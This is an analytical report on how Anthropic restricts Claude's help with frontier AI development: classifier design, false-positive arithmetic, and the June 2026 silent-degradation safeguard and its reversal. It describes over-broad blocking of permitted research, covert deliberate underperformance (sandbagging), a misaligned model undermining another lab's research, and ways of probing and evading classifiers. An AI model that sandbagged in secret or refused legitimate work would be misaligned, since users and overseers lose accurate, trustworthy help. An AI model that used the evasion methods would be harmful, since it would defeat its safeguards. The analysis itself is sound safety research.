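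In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a method for training the model, train it for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

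Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A separate program rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

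This comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own, so human guidance on methods seems to have helped little on these problems.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%, using only about 2,400 examples. The released model scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only these failures.

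Agents do less well at deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Research agents were also poor at finding where an agent had cheated. Wen and colleagues now consider designing good tests the main bottleneck in alignment research, so these weaknesses are serious. Some developers are trying to train models for such tasks anyway. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to plan the best first experiment for an alignment proposal. No program can score such a plan, so Claude Opus 4.5 criticises it, acting as an expert.

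Agents can therefore help with work in either field that can be scored reliably, but capabilities research probably has more such work, and its scores may also be available sooner. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test of a fix would take much longer than 30 minutes. They therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

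### The most and least separable work

On this evidence, work on jailbreak resistance, sycophancy and the removal of hazardous knowledge looks the easiest to separate from capabilities research. In the study by Ren and colleagues, more capable models scored no better in these areas, and often worse, so progress on them needs deliberate work. Agents also reduced sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks without a clear loss of general ability. However, that experiment rejected methods that lowered capability and accepted any that raised it, so it provides little evidence about whether such safety work also improves capabilities.

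Alignment work that aims for answers people prefer, or for truthfulness in the sense of factual accuracy, looks the hardest to separate from capabilities research, because more capable models do better at both. The same is probably true of weak-to-strong supervision, which is scored by the strong model's accuracy at tasks such as checking mathematics and code. A company without enough reliable labels would want the same accuracy for commercial reasons.

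Interpretability remains unplaced. Ren and colleagues left out research on the transparency of models because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Help with alignment research may not be separable from help with capabilities research, even where the results are. To reduce power-seeking, the agents nearly always used preference optimisation, a general method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. To reduce sycophancy, they trained the model on its own better answers. Both methods can make a model better at mathematics if the user changes the data and the benchmark.

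## Classifiers and the arithmetic of false positives

Alignment and capabilities research share many methods, so a developer that wants to withhold help with one has to sort requests as they arrive, usually with a classifier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier model development. The company explained how such a system works when it described the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model.

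### From request to decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage classifier system. A probe, a very small classifier, checks the model's internal activity on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cybersecurity requests. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

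Anthropic modelled these safeguards on an earlier system, which guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the details. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into thousands of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

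probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Each a is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges in the training data.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters, used as a separate classifier, needs about 8 billion.

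The probe runs while the model is still writing, and a single flag stops the rest of the answer, so one odd word could cut off a harmless reply. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time during training and penalised confident false alarms heavily.

If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Its training examples are synthetic, and come from a written set of rules about what the main model may and may not help with. It reads the user's request and the model's answer together. The final score combines both stages:

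final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system then blocks the answer if the final score is above a second threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0, the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so the answer goes through, although the probe alone would have stopped it. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

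In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The first version of the system had refused 0.38%. At the new rates, about 55,000 of a million requests would go to the second stage and 500 would be refused, so the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out that the first stage can therefore raise many false alarms, since each one uses some computing power but doesn't itself cause a refusal. But the first stage must miss few harmful requests, because the second stage never checks what the probe lets through.

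### Precision and the two error rates

A refusal rate of 0.05% does not reveal how many of the refusals were correct, or which users received the wrong ones. For that, a developer needs three other figures:

- Precision is the number of requests rightly flagged, divided by all the requests flagged.
- The false positive rate is the number of permitted requests flagged, divided by all the permitted requests.
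- The false negative rate is the number of restricted requests missed, divided by all the restricted requests.

A classifier can have a tiny false positive rate and still be wrong about most of what it flags, because the two error rates have different denominators from precision. In a made-up example, 200 of a million requests are frontier model development, which the developer wants to restrict. Another 2,000 are safety research that resembles it, such as a small pretraining study, and the rest are ordinary.

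| Kind of request | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model development | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Safety research close to the line | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Everything else | 997,800 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.038% | about 380 |

The false negative rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 0.02%, but only 180 of the 380 flags are correct, so precision is about 47%. The share of traffic flagged is close to the 0.03% that Anthropic first estimated for its restriction on frontier model development (quoted in Willison, 2026).

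Safety researchers send 0.2% of the requests in this example and receive half of the wrongful blocks. The classifier wrongly blocks one in twenty of their requests. If the errors were independent, a researcher who sent 50 such requests in a day would have a 92% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). In practice the errors probably cluster, so some projects are blocked repeatedly and others never.

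Cunningham and colleagues found a difference of this kind. They set a probe and two separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A developer that looks only at the overall refusal rate would miss this, so it needs to measure the false positive rate separately for people whose permitted work is closest to what it refuses.

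Precision also depends on how common the restricted requests are. If only 20 of the million requests were for frontier model development, the same classifier would catch 18 of them and still block about 200 permitted requests. Its precision would fall to 8%, although it would be no worse at telling restricted requests from permitted ones.

False positives are easier to measure than misses. To estimate precision, the developer can review the 380 flagged requests. The 20 missed requests are scattered among more than 999,000 others, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.2 missed requests on average. Developers therefore tend to measure misses with test prompts whose correct labels they already know, but these prompts may not resemble what real users send.

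### Moving the threshold

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more restricted requests but also blocks more permitted ones. The middle row of the table below is the example above, and the other two rows show the same classifier at other thresholds. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Frontier development caught, of 200 | Safety research blocked, of 2,000 | Other requests blocked | Precision |
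|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| Middle | 180 | 100 | 100 | 47% |
| Low | 196 | 400 | 998 | 12% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one catches 16 more restricted requests and blocks about 1,200 more permitted ones, or 75 for each extra catch. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a request is restricted, M the harm done by missing a restricted request, and B the harm done by blocking a permitted one. Allowing the request does an expected harm of p × M, while blocking it does (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the better choice when

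p > B ÷ (B + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being restricted. The threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

Anthropic has applied this kind of reasoning to cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. In June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

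The argument for a large margin is weaker for AI research. One detailed answer about a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe, so M is enormous. Building a frontier model takes a very large number of answers, so failing to block one usually helps a rival little. That failure may do about as much harm as delaying a safety study, which would justify a fairly high threshold. Some requests could be exceptions, such as one that yields a major improvement in training methods, but a classifier might not recognise those either.

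For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic prioritised "robustness and coverage" in its new classifiers so that it could release the model sooner, and left improving their precision for later. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that AI researchers objected almost immediately to the restriction on frontier model development.

### The nuclear classifier

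Classifiers should do better when the restricted subject is more distinctive. Anthropic built one for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts.

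In results Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

All the errors in the test were misses, which made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones. Nearly three quarters of the prompts must therefore have been concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73), whereas such conversations are rare in real traffic. The test also had too few harmless prompts to rule out a modest false positive rate. If there were 100 of them, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have had about a 5% chance of flagging none.

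When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it caught test attacks by staff who did not know it was running, but it also produced false positives. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors by summarising several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to identify them as harmless. There was time for this extra step because Anthropic was using the classifier to monitor conversations, whereas a classifier that blocks answers while users wait has to decide sooner.

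### Why a single request is not enough

For AI research, the missing context is more of a problem. Programmers normally divide a large project into small tasks, so engineers at a company training a frontier model ask an agent to fix a script that skips some files, speed up a data transfer, write a test for a settings file, or find out why a graph has a gap in it. A hospital or a weather service could send any of these requests, so the purpose can be unclear even when nobody is hiding it.

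A classifier that judges each task separately can catch the few that mention something distinctive, such as a pretraining pipeline spread over thousands of chips. The others look like ordinary programming, so a classifier that flagged them would also block a great deal of ordinary programming.

Evidence about a customer's purpose builds up over many requests. Suppose that one customer in 5,000 is building a frontier model, and that such a customer's requests are twice as likely as anyone else's to involve large data pipelines. One request of this type raises the probability that the customer is building a frontier model from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,500, which is far too low to act on. If each further request of this type were independent evidence, it would double the odds again. After twelve such requests, the odds would have grown by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, and the probability would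 be about 45%.

Real evidence would build up more slowly, because requests from the same project are not independent. A university group working on data pipelines will send many similar requests, and the twelfth adds little evidence to the first eleven. Evidence about a whole organisation can also mislead. Some companies employ both safety and capabilities researchers, and a developer that becomes more certain such a company builds frontier models is more likely to block its safety team too.

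Looking across sessions also requires someone to keep the data. Many businesses do not want an AI company to store their conversations, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of an updated model, describes a new system that stores the data on cloud infrastructure the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. This may work well when a single employee misuses the model, but it is a weak check when the developer wants to restrict the customer's own business.

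Purpose is also hard to judge in cybersecurity. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk tier includes penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. The work looks the same without permission, so Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block this tier for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users. On other models, it now exempts some vetted professionals.

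### How biology and cybersecurity blocks fell

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that a less capable model took over on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

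Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on professional research that could be used for harm.

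Most of this gain came from requests with little connection to weapons, such as interpreting a lab result, understanding symptoms or studying for a course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers whose work most resembles weapons research therefore gained little. An 85% cut is also easier to achieve when nearly everything was blocked to begin with.

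In cybersecurity, Anthropic reduced blocks partly by changing what it restricts. Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which computers run. Defenders usually have their software's source code, while attackers often do not. The distinction is imperfect because some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary, but a classifier can usually make it from the request without knowing who the user is.

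To measure the effect on defenders, Anthropic had a language model judge which sessions in a sample of real cybersecurity traffic were purely defensive. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, while its classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests. Fable 5.1 later adopted a similar rule, and Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of that reduction comes from the more permissive rule, not from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

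### Whether AI research allows similar gains

Part of the improvement in biology should carry over. A student asking how a neural network learns, or a shop predicting its sales, is as far from frontier model development as a patient asking about a lab result is from making a biological weapon. Detailed rules describing such uses, and training data that includes examples of them, should stop a classifier from flagging them.

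Suppose such a revision removes 85% of the wrongful blocks on ordinary requests in the worked example and changes nothing else. These blocks fall from 100 to 15, and precision rises from 47% to 61%, but the classifier still wrongly blocks one in twenty requests from safety researchers. Even if it never flagged an ordinary request again, precision would reach only 64%. To reach 90% while still catching 180 restricted requests, the developer would also have to reduce the wrongful blocks on safety research from 100 to 20, which is harder.

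A classifier could separate alignment requests from capabilities requests more easily if they differed as visibly as source code and binaries do. The most promising marker is the size of the training run, but many requests don't reveal it, and some safety studies need large runs.

In its cybersecurity rules for Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for vulnerabilities only where other widely available models could not find them, reasoning that defenders benefit from the searches it allows. A developer could likewise withhold only the help with AI research that a rival could not get from another model. Help with a standard training loop would clearly be allowed. But the classifier would have to judge how difficult a task is, the boundary would move whenever a competitor released a better model, and safety researchers with the hardest problems would still be blocked most often.

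Even the best classifier would make some errors. Suppose that 30 users send exactly the same request for a training loop, 20 of them to build frontier models and 10 to study safety. A classifier that sees only the request must treat all 30 alike. If it flags them all, its precision is 67% and it blocks all 10 safety researchers. If it flags none, it misses all 20 users who are building frontier models. Better training data would not help, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the users apart.

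Nuclear weapons are an easier case, because much of the technical detail that weapons designers need has little use in a hospital or a power station. The NNSA could also supply experts who agreed on what to look for. AI experts still disagree about whether RLHF did more for safety or for capabilities, so if a company asked them to label training examples, they would give conflicting answers on the requests that matter most. Using a language model to grade the results, as Anthropic did for defensive cybersecurity, would not remove this uncertainty. The Fable 5.1 announcement gives figures for the reduction in false positives in biology and cybersecurity, but none for frontier model development.

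## Refusal, fallback and silent degradation: the Claude Fable 5 case

When a classifier flags a request, the developer can have the model refuse, pass the request to a less capable model and tell the user (a fallback), or have the same model answer with its abilities secretly reduced (silent degradation). In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with silent degradation for requests involving frontier model development. Within two days the company had apologised and promised to use fallbacks instead.

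### What the user learns

| | Refusal | Fallback | Silent degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | No answer | An answer from a weaker model | A worse answer from the model they chose |
| What the user learns | That a safeguard applied, and perhaps why | That a safeguard applied, and which model answered | Nothing |
| What an honest user can do | Rephrase, complain or go elsewhere | The same, or accept the weaker answer | Check every answer closely, or avoid the model |
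| What someone evading the safeguard can do | Rephrase until the refusals stop | Rephrase until the notices stop | Compare the quality of many answers |

Even a refusal can go unnoticed when the user is a program. According to the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a blocked request to Anthropic's programming interface (API) returns the code 200, which normally means success, and lists refusal as the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could carry on as if it had received an answer.

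How much a fallback withholds depends on the gap between the two models. Anthropic reran its test of speeding up training code in June 2026, after finding that earlier scores had varied with the processor each run used. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, averaged a speedup of about 70 times. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, averaged about 33 times, less than the older Opus 4.7, which averaged about 51 times. On this task, a user switched from Fable 5's underlying model to the fallback lost about half the speedup. Part of the gap came from Opus 4.8 stopping early, usually after a single round of further improvements, so a user who told it to keep going might have recovered some of the difference.

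A fallback can also change how the model behaves. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, several measures of alignment became slightly worse because the older models that took over were less aligned, though they were also less able to help with anything dangerous.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's 9 June launch post for Fable 5 listed classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic promised in the post to inform users whenever one of these classifiers triggered a fallback. The post did not mention the restriction on frontier model development, which appeared only on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the original in full.

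The original passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards, unlike the others, "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 itself would still answer, but less effectively. Some news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, instead described quiet rerouting to a lesser model, which the passage ruled out.

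Anthropic named three ways to do this, as examples. The simplest is to modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Another is a steering vector, which changes the model's activations while it works:

new activations = old activations + αv

Here v is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers have linked to some behaviour, and α sets how hard to push. The last is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model that the developer can switch on for flagged requests alone. A common version adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large ones:

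W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B has only 8 columns and A has only 8 rows, together they contain 160,000 numbers, so the addition takes few resources to train and store.

None of these methods is certain to lower only the targeted ability. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, the latter of which the company tracks as part of its model welfare work. The launched version did not increase signs of distress. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards during development, the model raised several concerns, and Anthropic says the central ones were resolved before launch. Mythos 5 later preferred the visible version but still had some concerns about it.

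Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of the total and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would affect about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI companies probably send much more traffic than average, which would lower this share. Still, the safeguards could affect a substantial part of one laboratory's work even if almost no other customers encounter them.

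### Three reasons that point at different customers

The system card gave the two reasons already described. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up developers who lacked comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was, and it wanted to enforce its terms of service.

After the criticism, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune a third reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the safeguards would stop adversaries from using Claude to close the gap, for example by optimising their own chips. Understanding AI had already interpreted the original passage as aimed at rivals, especially in China.

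Each of these three reasons would justify restricting a different set of customers. The worry about safeguards applies to any developer, anywhere, that takes fewer precautions than Anthropic. The terms of service apply to every competitor, however careful. National security applies to companies in rival countries and does not justify turning away an American chip designer. None of the three gives much reason to refuse to help a university safety group with a small pretraining study, but a classifier that sees only the request has to treat that group like all the other customers.

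Anthropic also considers the restriction when assessing the risks of its own models. One such risk is that a misaligned Claude model might undermine research it is used for at another well-resourced AI laboratory. Anthropic counts the safeguards towards a "moderate" mitigating factor, since they give such laboratories less incentive to use Fable 5 for important work. It counts as a weaker factor the chance that the laboratory's own staff would notice "clumsy or inexplicable actions". Silent degradation would have made this second check less reliable, because staff who saw Fable 5 make a strange mistake could reasonably have blamed Anthropic's safeguard and not investigated further.

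### The objections

Most of the critics objected to the secrecy, and several objected to the restriction itself.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models (models whose weights anyone can download), made both complaints on the day of release, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to run the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though they annoyed users. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not used an ordinary classifier with a downgrade, as it did elsewhere. He argued that if frontier AI research were really a safety priority, the company would not have released the model with such an unclear filter for it. To him, this inconsistency made the measure look like a way to protect Anthropic's lead. He wrote that he could not trust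 the model for his own work.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to excuse monopolistic behaviour, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that researchers using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. The stated targets did not include such research, so this would happen only if the classifier made mistakes or Anthropic widened its scope.

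Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI company, took the policy to mean "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research," according to a Wired interview quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The programmer Simon Willison also disliked the policy's purpose, as well as its method. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), he objected to a model that corrupts its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and said he believed this was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention.

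Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, thought the policy would defeat its own purpose. He expected Anthropic to keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Howard proposed the reverse, with the laboratory that has the best model agreeing not to use it for frontier research and everyone else having access to it. Howard wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

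The first half of this is a fair criticism of a policy that claims to be about the overall pace of AI. The proposal is weaker. If everyone else can use the leading model for research, some other company will eventually advance the frontier by building a better one, and the rule would then apply to that company instead. Anthropic has also rejected stopping alone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes an essay in which the company welcomed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only with worldwide coordination, so that the "least cautious" developers could not use the time to catch up.

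*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, accepts that Anthropic may keep other companies from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if the motive is partly commercial, but calls the original secrecy a serious mistake. This seems right about a company's rights over its product, but it leaves open whether the restriction makes AI development any safer.

### What happened to safety researchers

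The evidence that the hidden version harmed safety research is mostly that researchers hesitated to use the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations, in the day after the release, with many friends who do safety research. They were "extremely hesitant" to use Fable 5 because they were unsure which projects the safeguards covered. The essay cites Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, as a public example.

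This evidence comes from one person's circle over 24 hours and includes no confirmed case of a degraded safety project. But affected researchers would have received no notice, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how many there were. The hesitation also did harm in itself, because someone who avoids the model altogether loses its help on every task, including the great majority that the classifier would never have flagged.

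After the policy had changed, a reader of the same essay described a flagged request. They had asked Fable 5 to check and try to fix possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint, and Opus 4.8 took over. The reader thought the work was still good, and added that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. Correcting a preprint is very different from building a pretraining pipeline, so this looks like a false positive, which the reader could report because of the notice.

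### The reversal

Anthropic changed course on Wednesday 10 June. A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Goldman reports that the apology came with a warning that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. A statement to The Register, summarised by Silicon Canals, described the targets more narrowly as data pipelines at frontier scale and kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that efficiently carries out one calculation, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular chip.

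Anthropic issued a revised system card on 11 June. In the apps, the latest Opus model now answers blocked requests, and a notice names that model. In the API, a blocked request stops by default, and the response gives the category of the block. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the hidden safeguards, since no released model would now run them.

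Lambert added a note to Interconnects that day praising the quick change. He said it addressed one of his main concerns, but not the loss of trust. Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but wrote that dropping the whole category of refusals would be much better.

### Whether hidden safeguards can be narrower

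Anthropic published its argument for secrecy only when it abandoned the policy. In a statement to developers that Willison quotes, it said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard "can be targeted more narrowly", and it said this had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival company wants help with a restricted task and each new wording of its request has a 2% chance of getting past the classifier. In 100 attempts, the rival has an 87% chance of finding a wording that works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the safeguard is visible, the rival can tell which wording worked because no notice appears. To prevent this, the developer has to flag requests that merely resemble restricted ones, including many from innocent users.

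If the safeguard is hidden, the rival has to judge from the quality of the answers whether a wording triggered it. Suppose the model normally completes 70% of such tasks and the degraded version 50%. The rival would need to run about 93 tasks with each of two wordings to tell them apart at the usual standards of statistical confidence. Testing 100 wordings would take more than 9,000 tasks. The developer can therefore draw the boundary close to what it wants to restrict.

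Attackers do use this kind of feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly revises a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. The method found prompts that worked generally against Anthropic's classifiers. Fable 5's launch also supports the claim that visible safeguards built in a hurry catch too much. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so up to 5% may have had one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and fell back. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.03% of traffic, because they cover different subjects and count different things, but the gap is very large.

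But silence hides the same information from honest users. A safety researcher who suspected Fable 5 of holding back would need a comparison of about the same size, which a large company can afford much more easily than a graduate student. One reader of the essay predicted that China would need only a few hours to recognise the pattern and would then treat sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a refusal. Another doubted this, since someone who had never seen the model's full ability at AI research would have nothing to compare it with. Both have a point. A rival could notice that Fable 5 beats older models at everything except pretraining and conclude that a safeguard was at work, but finding a wording that escapes the safeguard would still be expensive.

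Hidden errors are also harder to correct. The essay credits user complaints with much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers, and warns that hidden safeguards would end those complaints and could expand unnoticed. Anthropic could still have found some mistakes by reviewing flagged requests itself. But its reviewers would often not have known what the user wanted the code for, which mattered most. Users who see a notice can explain their purpose.

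The harm would have spread beyond the flagged requests too. In the earlier worked example, a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of requests from safety researchers. Suppose those requests fail half the time once the safeguard has weakened them, and the researchers' other requests fail a fifth of the time. The share of failures that involve a weakened request is then

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 12%

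The researcher cannot tell which failures the safeguard caused. If Fable 5 writes the code for testing a new alignment method and the test fails, the method may be bad, or the safeguard may have made the code bad. A refusal loses the researcher time, but silent degradation may also lead them to abandon a method that works. Anyone measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research would face a similar problem and could underestimate its ability.

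The essay also objects that if secrecy makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic had more reason to use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a single success could do far more damage. For example, Fable 5 could have pretended to search a program for vulnerabilities and reported none. One possible answer is that secrecy is tolerable only for very rare interventions, and the other safeguards triggered far too often. But a defender who was wrongly told that a program had no vulnerabilities might leave a real one in place, which suggests that the harm from a hidden error matters as well as its frequency.

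Anthropic's argument is most convincing as an explanation of a choice made under a launch deadline. A developer with little time has to choose between a narrow safeguard and a visible one, but with more time it can build one that is both. Events since June are consistent with this. All of Fable's frontier-development blocks have been visible since then, yet Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists frontier model development, biology and distillation as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The page gives no figures for these rates, either overall or for safety researchers.

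The same page describes another defence against probing. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before any output, in order to "disrupt coordinated attacks" on the safeguards. Cybersecurity blocks, where false positives are more common, are free if they come that early. Charging puts a price on each probe without hiding the result, but researchers also pay for some of the classifiers' mistakes. If an agent has 200,000 tokens of code and notes in its context when a request is blocked, reading them costs $1.60 at Fable 5.2's listed price of $8 per million input tokens, before any discount for stored text.

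### The restriction since June

As of December 2026, Anthropic still restricts help with frontier model development on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. It has extended the restriction to Opus 5.5, which has similar classifiers, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Flagged requests to any of these four models go to Opus 5, which has no fallback for frontier model development.

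The help available to everyone has therefore improved since June, when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic continues this way, the restriction will keep rivals a step behind its best public models without capping what they can do. That suits the aim of protecting a lead, but it does less to keep powerful development tools from companies with poor safeguards, because those companies still get each level of capability a little later.

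Anthropic's examples have also changed. They are now distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines, the first example in June, are no longer listed, though the list is not exhaustive. For Opus 5.5, the only example is kernels for certain chips. Few alignment projects need a new kernel for an unusual chip, so blocking such requests should hinder safety researchers little. Blocking help with distributed training would hinder them more, because the larger safety studies depend on it.

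A safety researcher can set off the classifier without asking about any of these subjects. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a training script elsewhere in the project may be enough. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may fall back again while the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, which is good advice for someone with an innocent project but is also how an attacker would probe the safeguard.

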